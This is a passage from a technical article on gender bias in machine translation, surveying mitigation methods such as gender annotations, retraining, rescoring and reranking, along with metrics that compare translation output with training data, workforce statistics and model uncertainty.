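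The decoding method also limits this kind of control. If a developer adds 800 feminine translations to the corpus of 950 masculine and 50 feminine ones, the training masculine ratio falls from 0.95 to 0.53. But if a model learns the new ratio exactly and always chooses the more likely form, it will still use the masculine in every sentence without a gender cue. Another 101 feminine translations would make the feminine more likely and switch all of those sentences to it.

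### Constraining a whole batch

Zhao and colleagues left their image model alone and corrected its labels afterwards. For each activity, they required the share of men among the labels to stay close to a target b\*:

b\* − γ ≤ men / (men + women) ≤ b\* + γ

The algorithm uses the training ratio as b\* and a margin γ of 0.05, and it attaches a penalty to each limit. In each of up to 100 rounds, the model relabels all the images with the penalties subtracted from its scores. The algorithm then raises the penalty for each limit that the labels still break and lowers the others. If an activity has too many men, the images where "man" has the smallest lead over "woman" switch to "woman" first.

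On the test images, mean amplification for activities fell from 0.042 to 0.025, a drop of 40.5 percent. For objects in a second image collection, it fell from 0.040 to 0.021, a drop of 47.5 percent. Accuracy hardly changed (from 24.14 to 24.01 percent for activities). The method did not satisfy every constraint, and 102 activities remained outside the margin, down from 149.

The formula does not require b\* to come from the training data. A developer could enter 0.5 or a workforce share instead, so the method can serve any aim expressed as a ratio. But Zhao and colleagues tested it only on images, and it is harder to apply to translation. The algorithm needs a large batch, while a translation service handles requests one at a time. The gender in one person's translation would also depend on the other texts in the batch. And for a profession with a ratio of 0.95, a margin of 0.05 allows anything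 from 0.90 to 1.00, so a system that always writes the masculine already meets the constraint.

### Telling the system the gender

Another remedy adds information to the input. In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation with Target Gender Annotations*, Stafanovičs, Bergmanis and Pinnis (2020) labelled the English words in their training data with the grammatical gender of their translations. For example, "secretary" is labelled F when its Latvian translation is "sekretāre" and M when it is "sekretārs". Their model receives these labels with the source sentence and learns to rely on them, whereas Niu and colleagues' model has to predict its gender tags.

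A system in use has no translation to take the labels from. Stafanovičs and colleagues therefore ran software that works out which noun a pronoun refers to, and labelled that noun with the pronoun's gender. They labelled all other words U, for unknown. To prepare the model for missing labels, they hid some at random during training and added a second copy of the corpus with every label set to U.

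The table gives the percentage of correct genders on WinoMT. In the last column, the labels come from the test's own answer key.

| From English into | Ordinary model | Labels from software | Labels from the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 66.7 | 81.5 | 89.0 |
| French | 48.6 | 74.4 | 81.5 |
| Russian | 32.3 | 51.4 | 55.9 |
| Lithuanian | 38.0 | 47.2 | 52.8 |
| Latvian | 27.9 | 39.3 | 42.7 |

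The software's labels raised accuracy by 25.8 points in French. Models still made many errors when every label was right (last column), so missing information is only part of the problem. When all labels were U, BLEU was about the same as for the ordinary models, except in Russian, where it was 0.4 lower.

The labels can also come from outside the text, for example from a chat user who has stated a gender. With an F label, a profession's ratio of 0.95 matters much less. Without a label, the model uses its default. The method therefore serves the aim of following a known gender but does not change how ambiguous sentences are translated. Stafanovičs and colleagues note that it does not improve the representation of non-binary people.

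### Retraining on 388 sentences

Saunders and Byrne got their best results by continuing training on just 388 sentences, which took minutes. The set contained "The [profession] finished his work" and "The [profession] finished her work" for each of 194 professions. Eluz and colleagues later used the same idea in their experiment with "He is the [profession]".

The cost is forgetting. A model that trains only on such sentences gradually loses its ability to translate others. Saunders and Byrne tried two ways to limit the damage. One adds a penalty to the training loss L:

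L′(θ) = L(θ) + λ Σ Fⱼ (θⱼ − θⱼᴮ)²

Here θⱼ is one of the model's parameters and θⱼᴮ is its value before the new training. Fⱼ estimates how much the original translations depend on that parameter, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps parameters that matter for ordinary translation near their old values and lets those that matter little change freely.

The second way, called lattice rescoring, uses two models. The original model writes a translation, and software lists versions of it that differ only in gender, such as "der Arzt" and "die Ärztin". The retrained model then chooses among these versions and can't change anything else. Each cell of the table gives WinoMT accuracy, then BLEU on ordinary text:

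| Method | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60.1 / 42.7 | 49.6 / 27.8 | 51.3 / 23.8 |
| Brief retraining | 78.3 / 40.8 | 68.6 / 26.7 | 65.7 / 22.9 |
| Long retraining | 85.3 / 36.5 | 72.4 / 25.3 | 72.6 / 22.5 |
| Retraining with the penalty | 74.2 / 42.2 | 67.8 / 27.2 | 65.2 / 23.3 |
| Original model, rescored after long retraining | 81.7 / 42.5 | 68.4 / 27.7 | 63.8 / 23.6 |

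Long retraining gave the highest accuracy but lowered the German BLEU score by more than six points. Rescoring kept most of the accuracy gain in German and Spanish with almost no loss in BLEU. It also works on systems that outsiders can't retrain. It raised the accuracy of Google's German translations of WinoMT from 59.4 to 80.0 percent.

When the 388 sentences included none of WinoMT's professions, accuracy after brief retraining was lower, at 71.2 percent in German, 64.1 in Spanish and 56.5 in Hebrew. These scores were still well above the original model's, so most of the improvement in German and Spanish did not depend on including those professions. About two thirds of the improvement in Hebrew did depend on including them.

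In *Reducing Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Counterfactual Data Generation* (2023), Microsoft researchers tried to avoid forgetting by retraining models on gender-swapped sentences from the original corpus, which are more varied and closer to ordinary text than a repeated template. Slator's *Overcoming ‘Male-As-Norm’ Behavior in Machine Translation* reports that WinoMT accuracy improved by 19 percent in Italian, 23 percent in Spanish and 21.6 percent in French without a significant loss of quality.

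### Searching for the right gender

Reranking picks a candidate translation whose gender matches the pronoun. It needs no retraining, but it fails when none of the 20 candidates matches. Saunders and colleagues therefore added a second search, restricted to versions of the first translation that differ only in gender. If the first search returns "el médico", the second also covers "la médica".

With both steps, and with software to work out who the pronoun refers to, accuracy rose from 60.1 to 81.8 percent in German, from 47.8 to 63.5 in Spanish and from 47.5 to 62.8 in Hebrew. BLEU fell by at most 0.1. The German accuracy equals the best rescoring result without a second translation model. The method requires an additional search for every sentence and language-analysis software for both languages.

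The known gender can also come from earlier text. The phrase "Calderon, who had led polls", from a news sentence, has no gendered pronoun, and the system translated "who" as the masculine German "der". Earlier sentences showed that Calderon was a woman, and with that information reranking selected the version with the feminine "die". The method can also handle new gendered forms if the candidate list contains them. Saunders and colleagues added to each of 1,826 lists one translation with placeholders for non-binary forms, which their model would not have produced by itself, and reranking found it in 92 percent of cases.

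### When more context makes the skew worse

Many cues lie in a neighbouring sentence, so a system given more text should make fewer errors. Gete and Etchegoyhen (2024), in *Does Context Help Mitigate Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation?*, compared models that translate single sentences with models that also receive the preceding English sentence. They checked whether each model scored the correct translation of each test sentence higher than a version in the other gender.

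Context raised accuracy for women from 16 to 47 percent in German and from 14 to 42 percent in French. Accuracy for men was already above 90 percent and changed little. The gains for women were larger in jobs that stereotypes associate with them:

| Women in | German, without → with context | French, without → with context |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically feminine jobs | 17.3 → 56.0 | 21.3 → 49.3 |
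| Stereotypically masculine jobs | 18.0 → 40.0 | 8.7 → 30.9 |

Both groups of women gained, but the gap between them grew from almost nothing to 16 points in German and from 13 to 18 points in French. These scores are for translations supplied to the model. When the German model wrote its own translations, the share with correct feminine forms was much lower, rising from 5 to 23 percent.

Context can do harm when it contains no cue to gender. Gete and Etchegoyhen tested Basque–Spanish models on parliamentary sentences whose source text never reveals the gender. Without context, the model preferred the correct form in 90 percent of the masculine cases and 10 percent of the feminine ones. With the preceding sentence as context, the figures were 98 and 2 percent. Since the input gave no indication of gender, these figures measure the model's default, which rose from 90 to 98 percent masculine.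 With context from TED talks instead, the default was 88 percent masculine.

Gete and Etchegoyhen suggest that the preceding sentence identifies the text as political, and political text strongly favours masculine forms. If so, the model may have matched one part of its training data more closely, which would explain why feminine forms nearly disappeared from its output.

### What correcting the gender costs

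Accuracy scores don't measure how much a wrong gender matters to the person who has to fix it. In *What the Harm?*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024) measured this with 88 participants, mostly professional translators, who corrected Google Translate's output in Italian, Spanish or German. Each set had 250 sentences, and different participants produced the feminine and masculine versions of each sentence.

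Participants took an average of 2 hours 27 minutes to produce the feminine versions of a set and 1 hour 8 minutes to produce the masculine versions, or about 35 and 16 seconds per sentence. They had to change 221 of the 250 sentences for the feminine and only 64 for the masculine. The difference was smallest when the English stated the gender, where the feminine took 36 percent longer than the masculine. For ambiguous sentences in German, the feminine took more than four times as long (2 hours 12 minutes against 30 minutes).

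Savoldi and colleagues also estimated a price for an Italian text of 5,629 words. If the client pays by the amount of editing, the feminine version costs €202.63 and the masculine €177.30. If the client pays by the word, both cost €177.30, and the translator isn't paid for the extra editing the feminine version needs.

All the test sentences mention people in gendered terms, as a biography would, so the difference would be smaller in most other texts. Across sentences, the gender gap in BLEU, an automatic score, correlated only weakly with the gap in editing (−0.19) and in time (−0.18), so a remedy that improves such a score may save users little work.

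### Writing both forms, or neither

If a system shows both feminine and masculine forms, a woman can choose hers without editing the translation. Google introduced this in 2018 for single English words translated into French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. According to its help page, Google Translate now offers both forms for single words in several languages, and for short phrases and sentences in fewer. It lists the two forms alphabetically by label, so with English labels the feminine comes first.

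Two versions are not enough for "The secretary was angry with the boss", which has four correct Spanish translations. With n ambiguous people, there are 2ⁿ. Garg, Gheini and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation*, have the model write a single translation with a choice at each gendered point:

(El secretario / La secretaria) estaba (enojado / enojada) con (el jefe / la jefa)

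Three choices allow eight combinations, but four of them break gender agreement, such as "el secretario" with "enojada". The model therefore also learns to link each choice to an English noun. "Secretario" and "enojado" are both linked to "secretary", so they change together. Garg and colleagues also require that the versions differ only in gender, and that translations offer no choice when the sentence specifies the gender, as in "She is a boss".

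Such a system shows both forms of an ambiguous noun, however rare one of them is in the training data, so a training masculine ratio of 0.95 no longer determines what users see. Errors arise instead when the model misjudges whether a noun is ambiguous. The method covers only masculine and feminine forms.

Neutral wording includes everyone in one text, but it often requires rephrasing. *FairQE*, the 2026 system for judging translation quality, generates feminine, masculine and neutral versions by replacing individual words, and its model is instructed to return nothing where this is impossible. Human translators can rephrase more freely. In *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025), they turned German "die Rentner" (the pensioners) into "die Menschen in Rente" (people in retirement). When three translators neutralised the same sentences, their solutions were identical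 in only 9 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the language.

That study tested five open language models on European Parliament sentences translated into Italian, Spanish, German and Greek. Half the sentences stated a gender. The models had to label each sentence as gendered or neutral and then translate it accordingly. They labelled most sentences correctly and handled stated genders well, but they often gave a gendered translation to a sentence they had labelled neutral. For several models and languages, fewer than half of the sentences labelled neutral got a neutral translation.

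Detailed instructions helped, especially with the larger models, and Qwen 2.5 72B did best overall. An analysis of that model suggests that it labelled a sentence gendered when it found words like "he" or "her" and neutral otherwise. The label then influenced neutral and gendered translations about equally. All five models date from 2024, so current ones may do better.

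## How can the match be judged when the training data are not public?

The binned comparison needs a count from the training data, which most developers of commercial translation systems and large language models don't publish. Nobody outside OpenAI can make this comparison for GPT-5, for example. The check is easy when the corpus is public. Conti and colleagues found that 116 of the 138 feminine forms their Conformer produced in Spanish were the rarer form in its training data.

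Publishing the training text would not be enough to judge the match, because most of the text is monolingual and its gender ratio can differ from that of the English–Spanish sentence pairs. If "doctor" is masculine 70 percent of the time in all the Spanish training text but 85 percent of the time in the sentence pairs, a model with a gender preference of 0.80 exaggerates the masculine relative to all the text and understates it relative to the pairs.

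Later training also changes the output. *Translate With Care* (2025) examines the pronouns that translation models use in English. On its tests of bias, mBART used a gender-neutral pronoun in 0.72 percent of cases. After further training on sentences from the same study, it did so in 93.37 percent, although its original training text had not changed.

Developers may also select or reward translations with automatic quality metrics, which have the masculine skew described earlier. *GAMBIT+* (Filandrianos, Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues, 2025) found the same overall tendency across ten metrics. Training guided by such a metric could make a model's output more masculine than its corpus, though the study did not test this.

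### Comparing Google Translate with the workforce

The first large studies used employment figures in place of the training ratio. For *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2018), Prates, Avelar and Lamb used Google Translate in April 2018 to translate sentences like the Hungarian "ő egy mérnök" ("he/she is an engineer") into English. They tested 1,019 occupations from US labour statistics in 12 languages in which such sentences need not mark gender. They assumed that a translation tool should reflect no more inequality than exists in society.

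The English had a male pronoun in 58.9 percent of cases, a female one in 11.8 percent and a neutral one in 15.9 percent. In the rest, the researchers could not identify a pronoun. Women thus got 17 percent of the gendered pronouns, while Prates and colleagues put their share of these jobs at 41.3 percent. (Weighting their 22 job categories by the number of occupations in each gives about 37 percent.) The gap varied greatly by category:

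| Category | Women in the workforce (%) | Female share of gendered pronouns (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare practitioners | 75.0 | 30 |
| Education | 73.0 | 31 |
| Life, physical and social science | 47.4 | 7 |
| Architecture and engineering | 16.2 | 3 |
| Construction and extraction | 3.0 | 12 |

In construction, the output contained a larger share of women than the workforce did. The source language mattered even more. Of the gendered pronouns, 37 percent were female in translations from Hungarian, 4 percent in those from Malay and none in those from Japanese. The US workforce is the same in all three comparisons, so these differences must come from the training data, the system or the wording of the test sentences. Some sentences also contained a gender cue. For example, the Hungarian word that Prates and colleagues give for "nurse", "ápolónő", ends in the word for "woman".

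The 37 percent for Hungarian is close to women's overall share of the jobs, but the total can match even when many individual jobs are wrong. Farkas and Németh checked this for Hungarian in April 2020, with 742 occupations. By then Google Translate offered both pronouns for some single sentences, so they used its document translation, which still gave only one.

They also objected to comparing a single pronoun directly with a percentage. If women hold 60 percent of the jobs in an occupation, a system that always gives the same answer cannot match that figure. The best it can do is write "she", which misrepresents the 40 percent who are men. Farkas and Németh call this the optimal error, E₀, and measure bias as

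B = (Eₜ − E₀) / E₀

where Eₜ is the error of the actual translation. Women make up 73 percent of Hungarian statisticians, but Google Translate wrote "he". Its error was therefore 73 against an optimal 27, and B is (73 − 27) / 27, or 1.7.

This allows for the step that any majority choice produces, but it has an odd consequence. Once the pronoun is wrong, B depends only on how lopsided the occupation is. A job that is 99 percent female scores 98, and the highest score in the study was 173. The share of occupations with the wrong pronoun is easier to interpret:

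| Reference | All occupations wrong (%) | Mostly female occupations wrong (%) | Mostly male occupations wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungarian census, 2011 | 35 | 67 | 14 |
| US workforce, 2011 | 44 | 73 | 22 |
| Hungarian opinion survey | 20 | 50 | 4.5 |

The survey covered only 100 of the occupations. The error rate against the Hungarian census for those 100 was 30 percent, which is the fair figure to compare with the 20 percent. A thousand Hungarian adults took part, and each rated 20 jobs on a six-point scale from very masculine to very feminine. Only a fifth said they had judged by the proportion of men and women in the job. Physical demands and personality traits were more common reasons.

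### Why the workforce can't stand in for the text

A corpus might record such perceptions better than it records headcounts, but neither the census nor the survey measures what the corpus contains. Suppose women hold 60 percent of the jobs in a profession, and a corpus mentions the profession 100 times. Forty mentions describe particular people, 24 women and 16 men. The other 60 are general statements in which the writers use the masculine generically. The training masculine ratio is 76/100. A model with a gender preference of 0.76 matches its training data exactly, but it looks 36 points too masculine when compared with the workforce, which is 40 percent male.

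In the German count described earlier, masculine forms dominated even though half of the professions employ mostly women in the US, which suggests that real gaps can be this large. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues point out that who writes the text also matters, because people with more power have more influence over what is written and kept.

Employment statistics also group jobs differently than ordinary language does. *Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?* (2024), which studies the gender of people mentioned by occupation in Wikipedia and Reddit, had to match "attendant" with a US category that covers flight attendants, parking attendants and bartenders' helpers. For "sheriff", it used the figure for police officers. A difference between the gender ratios in text and in the workforce can therefore come from the matching alone.

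It is also hard to choose which country's figures to compare the output with. Google Translate initially used United Nations and European Parliament transcripts as training data, according to Prates and colleagues, and from 2014 also used contributions from its users. Farkas and Németh used both Hungarian and US figures because the training text could reflect either society.

### One output, two references

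Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues made the choice of reference explicit. Their 9,805 ambiguous English texts cover an international classification of occupations and include short stories, news reports and conversations. A language model then identified the gender of each occupation in the Greek and French translations. Their measure is

normalised difference = (p − p_ref) / p_ref

where p is the share of masculine forms in the output and p_ref is the share in the reference. A result of 0 means that the two agree, and 1 means that the masculine is twice as common as expected. The same formula works for the feminine.

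With a reference of 0.5, Google Translate scored 0.92 in French and 0.97 in Greek, or masculine shares of 96 and 98.5 percent. Claude scored 0.82 in French and 0.90 in Greek, or 91 and 95 percent. These shares exclude translations that left the gender unspecified, which made up roughly 10 to 15 percent in French and less than 10 percent in Greek.

Both systems always translated "legislator" into Greek as masculine, so p is 1. Against an even split, the score is (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 1. Men made up 92.3 percent of Greek legislators in 2014 and 56.2 percent in 2022, which gives scores of 0.08 and 0.78. The same translations therefore get a bias score about nine times as high with the 2022 figure. A model trained mostly on older texts could score badly against that figure because it accurately reproduced the gender ratio in those texts.

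Dividing by p_ref also makes scores hard to compare between jobs. Murillo and colleagues used the same measure, under the name GRAPE, for translations from Basque, which has no grammatical gender. They adapted WinoMT into 1,827 Basque sentences and compared the Spanish and French translations with Basque employment figures from July 2025. In Spanish, "housekeeper" had a masculine score of 23.4 and "tailor" had 12.4, so housekeepers seem to be the worse case. But men are only 3.5 percent of Basque housekeepers and 7.3 percent of tailors. Working backwards, the masculine shares in the output are about 85 percent for housekeepers and 98 percent for tailors. (The conversion is approximate, since the score for "cashier" is slightly above the maximum that the published workforce share allows.)

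### What a correlation with the workforce leaves out

Murillo and colleagues also calculated how strongly the gender shares in the translations correlated with those in the workforce, occupation by occupation. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means no linear relationship. These are some of their results:

| System | Basque–Spanish | Basque–French |
|---|---|---|
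| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| NLLB-200 (3.3B) | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Latxa 3.1 70B | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Google Translate | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

NLLB-200, an encoder-decoder model from 2022, did about as well as GPT-5. The language models in the table date from 2024 and 2025, and their successors may behave differently. Latxa is a version of Llama 3.1 with additional training for Basque, and that training nearly doubled the correlation in Spanish. Latxa may have learned more about who does which job in the Basque Country, or it may only have interpreted the Basque sentences more accurately.

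A system's masculine shares can correlate strongly with the workforce's and still be very different from them. If a system's masculine share were always 80 percent plus a fifth of the workforce's masculine share, the correlation would be perfect, but a job with no men would still be masculine in 80 percent of translations. The Basque results somewhat resemble this example. Every system used the masculine more often overall, and "nurse" was the only occupation that several of them translated mostly as feminine.

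*Translate With Care* found a similar skew in English pronouns. In the paper's bias tests, Google Translate used "he" 75.3 percent of the time and "she" 19.5 percent. In leadership roles and traditionally masculine settings, male pronouns were five to six times as common as female ones. GPT-4's ratio there was only slightly lower, at four or five to one.

### Measuring the default itself

Researchers can also drop the outside reference and measure only what a system does without a gender cue. Manna and colleagues do this with Prior Bias, the default that they measure on WinoMT sentences rewritten with "they":

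Prior Bias (masculine) = masculine forms / (masculine forms + feminine forms)

Translations in which the software detects no gender don't count. The formula looks like the training masculine ratio, but it pools the translations of all professions. A model that always translates 85 percent of professions as masculine and the rest as feminine gets the same result as one that uses the feminine 15 percent of the time for each profession. Like the majority choice, the measure doesn't show how strongly the model prefers one gender for each profession.

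Manna and colleagues applied it to Llama 2 and its two further-trained versions, TowerBase and TowerInstruct. All three have 7 billion parameters and are decoder-only, meaning they handle the source and the translation as one continuous text. The table compares them with three encoder-decoder systems from an earlier study by the same group. All figures are percentages for English–Italian.

| Model | Correct gender | Correct gender for women | Both correct in a "he"/"she" pair | Prior Bias (masculine) |
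|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 48.9 | 23.3 | 13.1 | 85.3 |
| TowerBase | 47.4 | 22.6 | 12.3 | 85.6 |
| TowerInstruct | 58.6 | 52.0 | 36.7 | 75.2 |
| OPUS-MT | 42.6 | 20.6 | 6.1 | Not reported |
| NLLB-200 | 57.0 | 41.8 | 30.2 | Not reported |
| mBART | 60.9 | 46.5 | 38.5 | Not reported |

The best encoder-decoder system, mBART, got slightly more genders right than TowerInstruct. It is unclear whether the newer kind of model has a stronger masculine default, because there are no Prior Bias figures for the older systems.

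The instruction tuning that turned TowerBase into TowerInstruct more than doubled accuracy for women but lowered it for men from 78.4 to 72.9 percent, so some of the gain came from a general shift towards feminine forms. Among pairs with both sentences correct, 73 percent involved stereotypically female jobs in Llama 2, while the split was almost even in TowerInstruct. Manna and colleagues don't know which part of the tuning caused these changes.

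Prior Bias also fell, though the excluded translations could account for some of the drop. On the ordinary WinoMT sentences, the software found no gender in 9.4 percent of Llama 2's translations and 12.8 percent of TowerInstruct's. If the rates were the same for the "they" sentences, the true masculine share could be from 77 to 87 percent for Llama 2 and from 66 to 78 percent for TowerInstruct. These ranges barely overlap, so the drop is probably real.

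TowerBase and TowerInstruct share the same pretraining, but their defaults differ by ten points. Even a perfect count of the pretraining text could therefore match at most one of them.

### A default inside an accuracy score

Accuracy scores can also obscure gender defaults. In *Mitigating Gender Bias in English-Ukrainian Machine Translation Models*, Ivanovs, Welsh and Selenica (2026) tested OPUS-MT and mBART on 81 occupations in ten sentence patterns. Two patterns are about "Anne", two are about "Tom" and six don't reveal a gender. For those six, the main score counts masculine forms as correct because they are the usual default in Ukrainian.

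A system that always wrote the masculine would therefore score 80 percent. OPUS-MT scored 76.4 and mBART 81.8, so these scores are weak evidence of whether either system follows gender cues. The separate results are more useful. In "Anne is a [profession]", OPUS-MT got the gender right 13.6 percent of the time and mBART 42.0 percent. With "Tom", both reached 91.4 percent.

For the six patterns without a cue, the "accuracy" is the masculine share, which averages 88 percent for both models. With mBART, changing "Jessie is a nice [profession]" to "Jessie is a poor [profession]" lowered that share from 95.1 to 65.4 percent. Any single figure for how often a model defaults to the masculine therefore depends on the test sentences.

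Ivanovs and colleagues then had a Ukrainian language model, Lapa, correct the gender in the translations, and gave it the gender of each source sentence. For "Anne is a [profession]", accuracy rose to 79.0 percent with OPUS-MT and 82.7 percent with mBART. The translation model's training data alone could not explain the genders that users of a combined system like this would see.

### Should a model be less certain without a cue?

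Staliūnaitė and colleagues propose a test that needs neither a corpus nor workforce figures. A model should be more certain of the gender when the source states it than when the source leaves it open. They measure uncertainty by entropy. For two genders and a masculine probability p, it is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when the model always chooses the same gender and 1 when the genders are equally likely. The comparison is then

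ΔH = (H with a cue − H without a cue) / average of the two

and a good result is negative. The mechanic example from earlier fails the test. The Spanish samples were mixed with "she", an entropy of 0.92, but all masculine with "they", an entropy of 0. The cue made the model less certain because it conflicted with the default.

In their main results, Staliūnaitė and colleagues use a broader entropy, which reflects how similar in meaning the sampled translations are and can exceed 1. These are the figures for OPUS-MT:

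| From English into | With a cue | Without a cue | ΔH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 1.23 | 1.12 | 0.09 |
| French | 1.79 | 1.43 | 0.20 |
| Ukrainian | 1.96 | 2.16 | −0.10 |
| Russian | 1.56 | 1.68 | −0.08 |

The Spanish and French models fail the test even though they translate better overall than the Ukrainian and Russian models, which pass. This broader entropy also rises when the samples differ in ways unrelated to gender, so the figures are only indirect evidence about gender.

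Uncertainty is also a poor substitute for faithfulness. A model that followed every cue and otherwise matched a training ratio of 0.95 would have an entropy of 0 with a cue and 0.29 without one, so it would pass a test based on uncertainty. A model with a preference of 0.5 would pass too, whatever its corpus contained. Entropy can't show which gender a model favours, because it is the same for 95 percent masculine and 95 percent feminine output.

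### Testing a model with an open corpus

Some developers publish the text they train their language models on. *How far can bias go?* (2024) compares how often men and women appear in each occupation in one such corpus, Dolma, and in the output of OLMo, a family of models trained on it. The base model's proportions were close to those in the corpus, but for every occupation, women were less common in its output than in the corpus. The decoding method made little difference to the base model's results, whereas results for the instruction-tuned versions depended on the settings.

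That study examined generated text, not translations. There appears to be no published study that compares the gender ratios in an open language-model corpus with the same model's translations. One could work as follows:

1. Choose a model whose developers have published the text from every stage of training, along with a saved copy of the model from each stage. The corpus must contain plenty of text in the target language, which rules out collections that are mainly English.
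2. For each profession, count two masculine ratios. The first, t, covers all the target-language text. The second, s, covers only translations of English sentences without a gender cue. Finding these pairs is the hardest part, because a web corpus doesn't label them.
3. Have each saved copy translate new sentences without a cue, and calculate the gender preference, p, for each profession. Use several wordings of the instruction, since Murillo and colleagues warn that small changes can noticeably alter the translations.
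4. Estimate how much each ratio contributes, using log-odds, where L(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)):

L(p) = a + b × L(t) + c × L(s)

If the model copies the ratio in its translation pairs, c is 1 and the other two numbers are 0. If it copies the ratio in the target language in general, b is 1 and the others are 0. A positive a means that the model shifts every profession further towards the masculine, and b + c above 1 suggests that it exaggerates majorities. The two ratios will usually be similar, so the professions for which they differ most are the most useful for determining which one the model copies.

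Repeating the estimate for each saved copy of the model would show when the match with the corpus weakens, but not whether the ratios cause the preferences. To test that, researchers could continue training several copies of the model on the same sentences, with a different share of masculine forms for each copy, as Niu and colleagues did with capital letters.

Developers of closed models could run the same counts privately. They would need to publish only the two ratios for each profession, which would reveal almost nothing about the training text.
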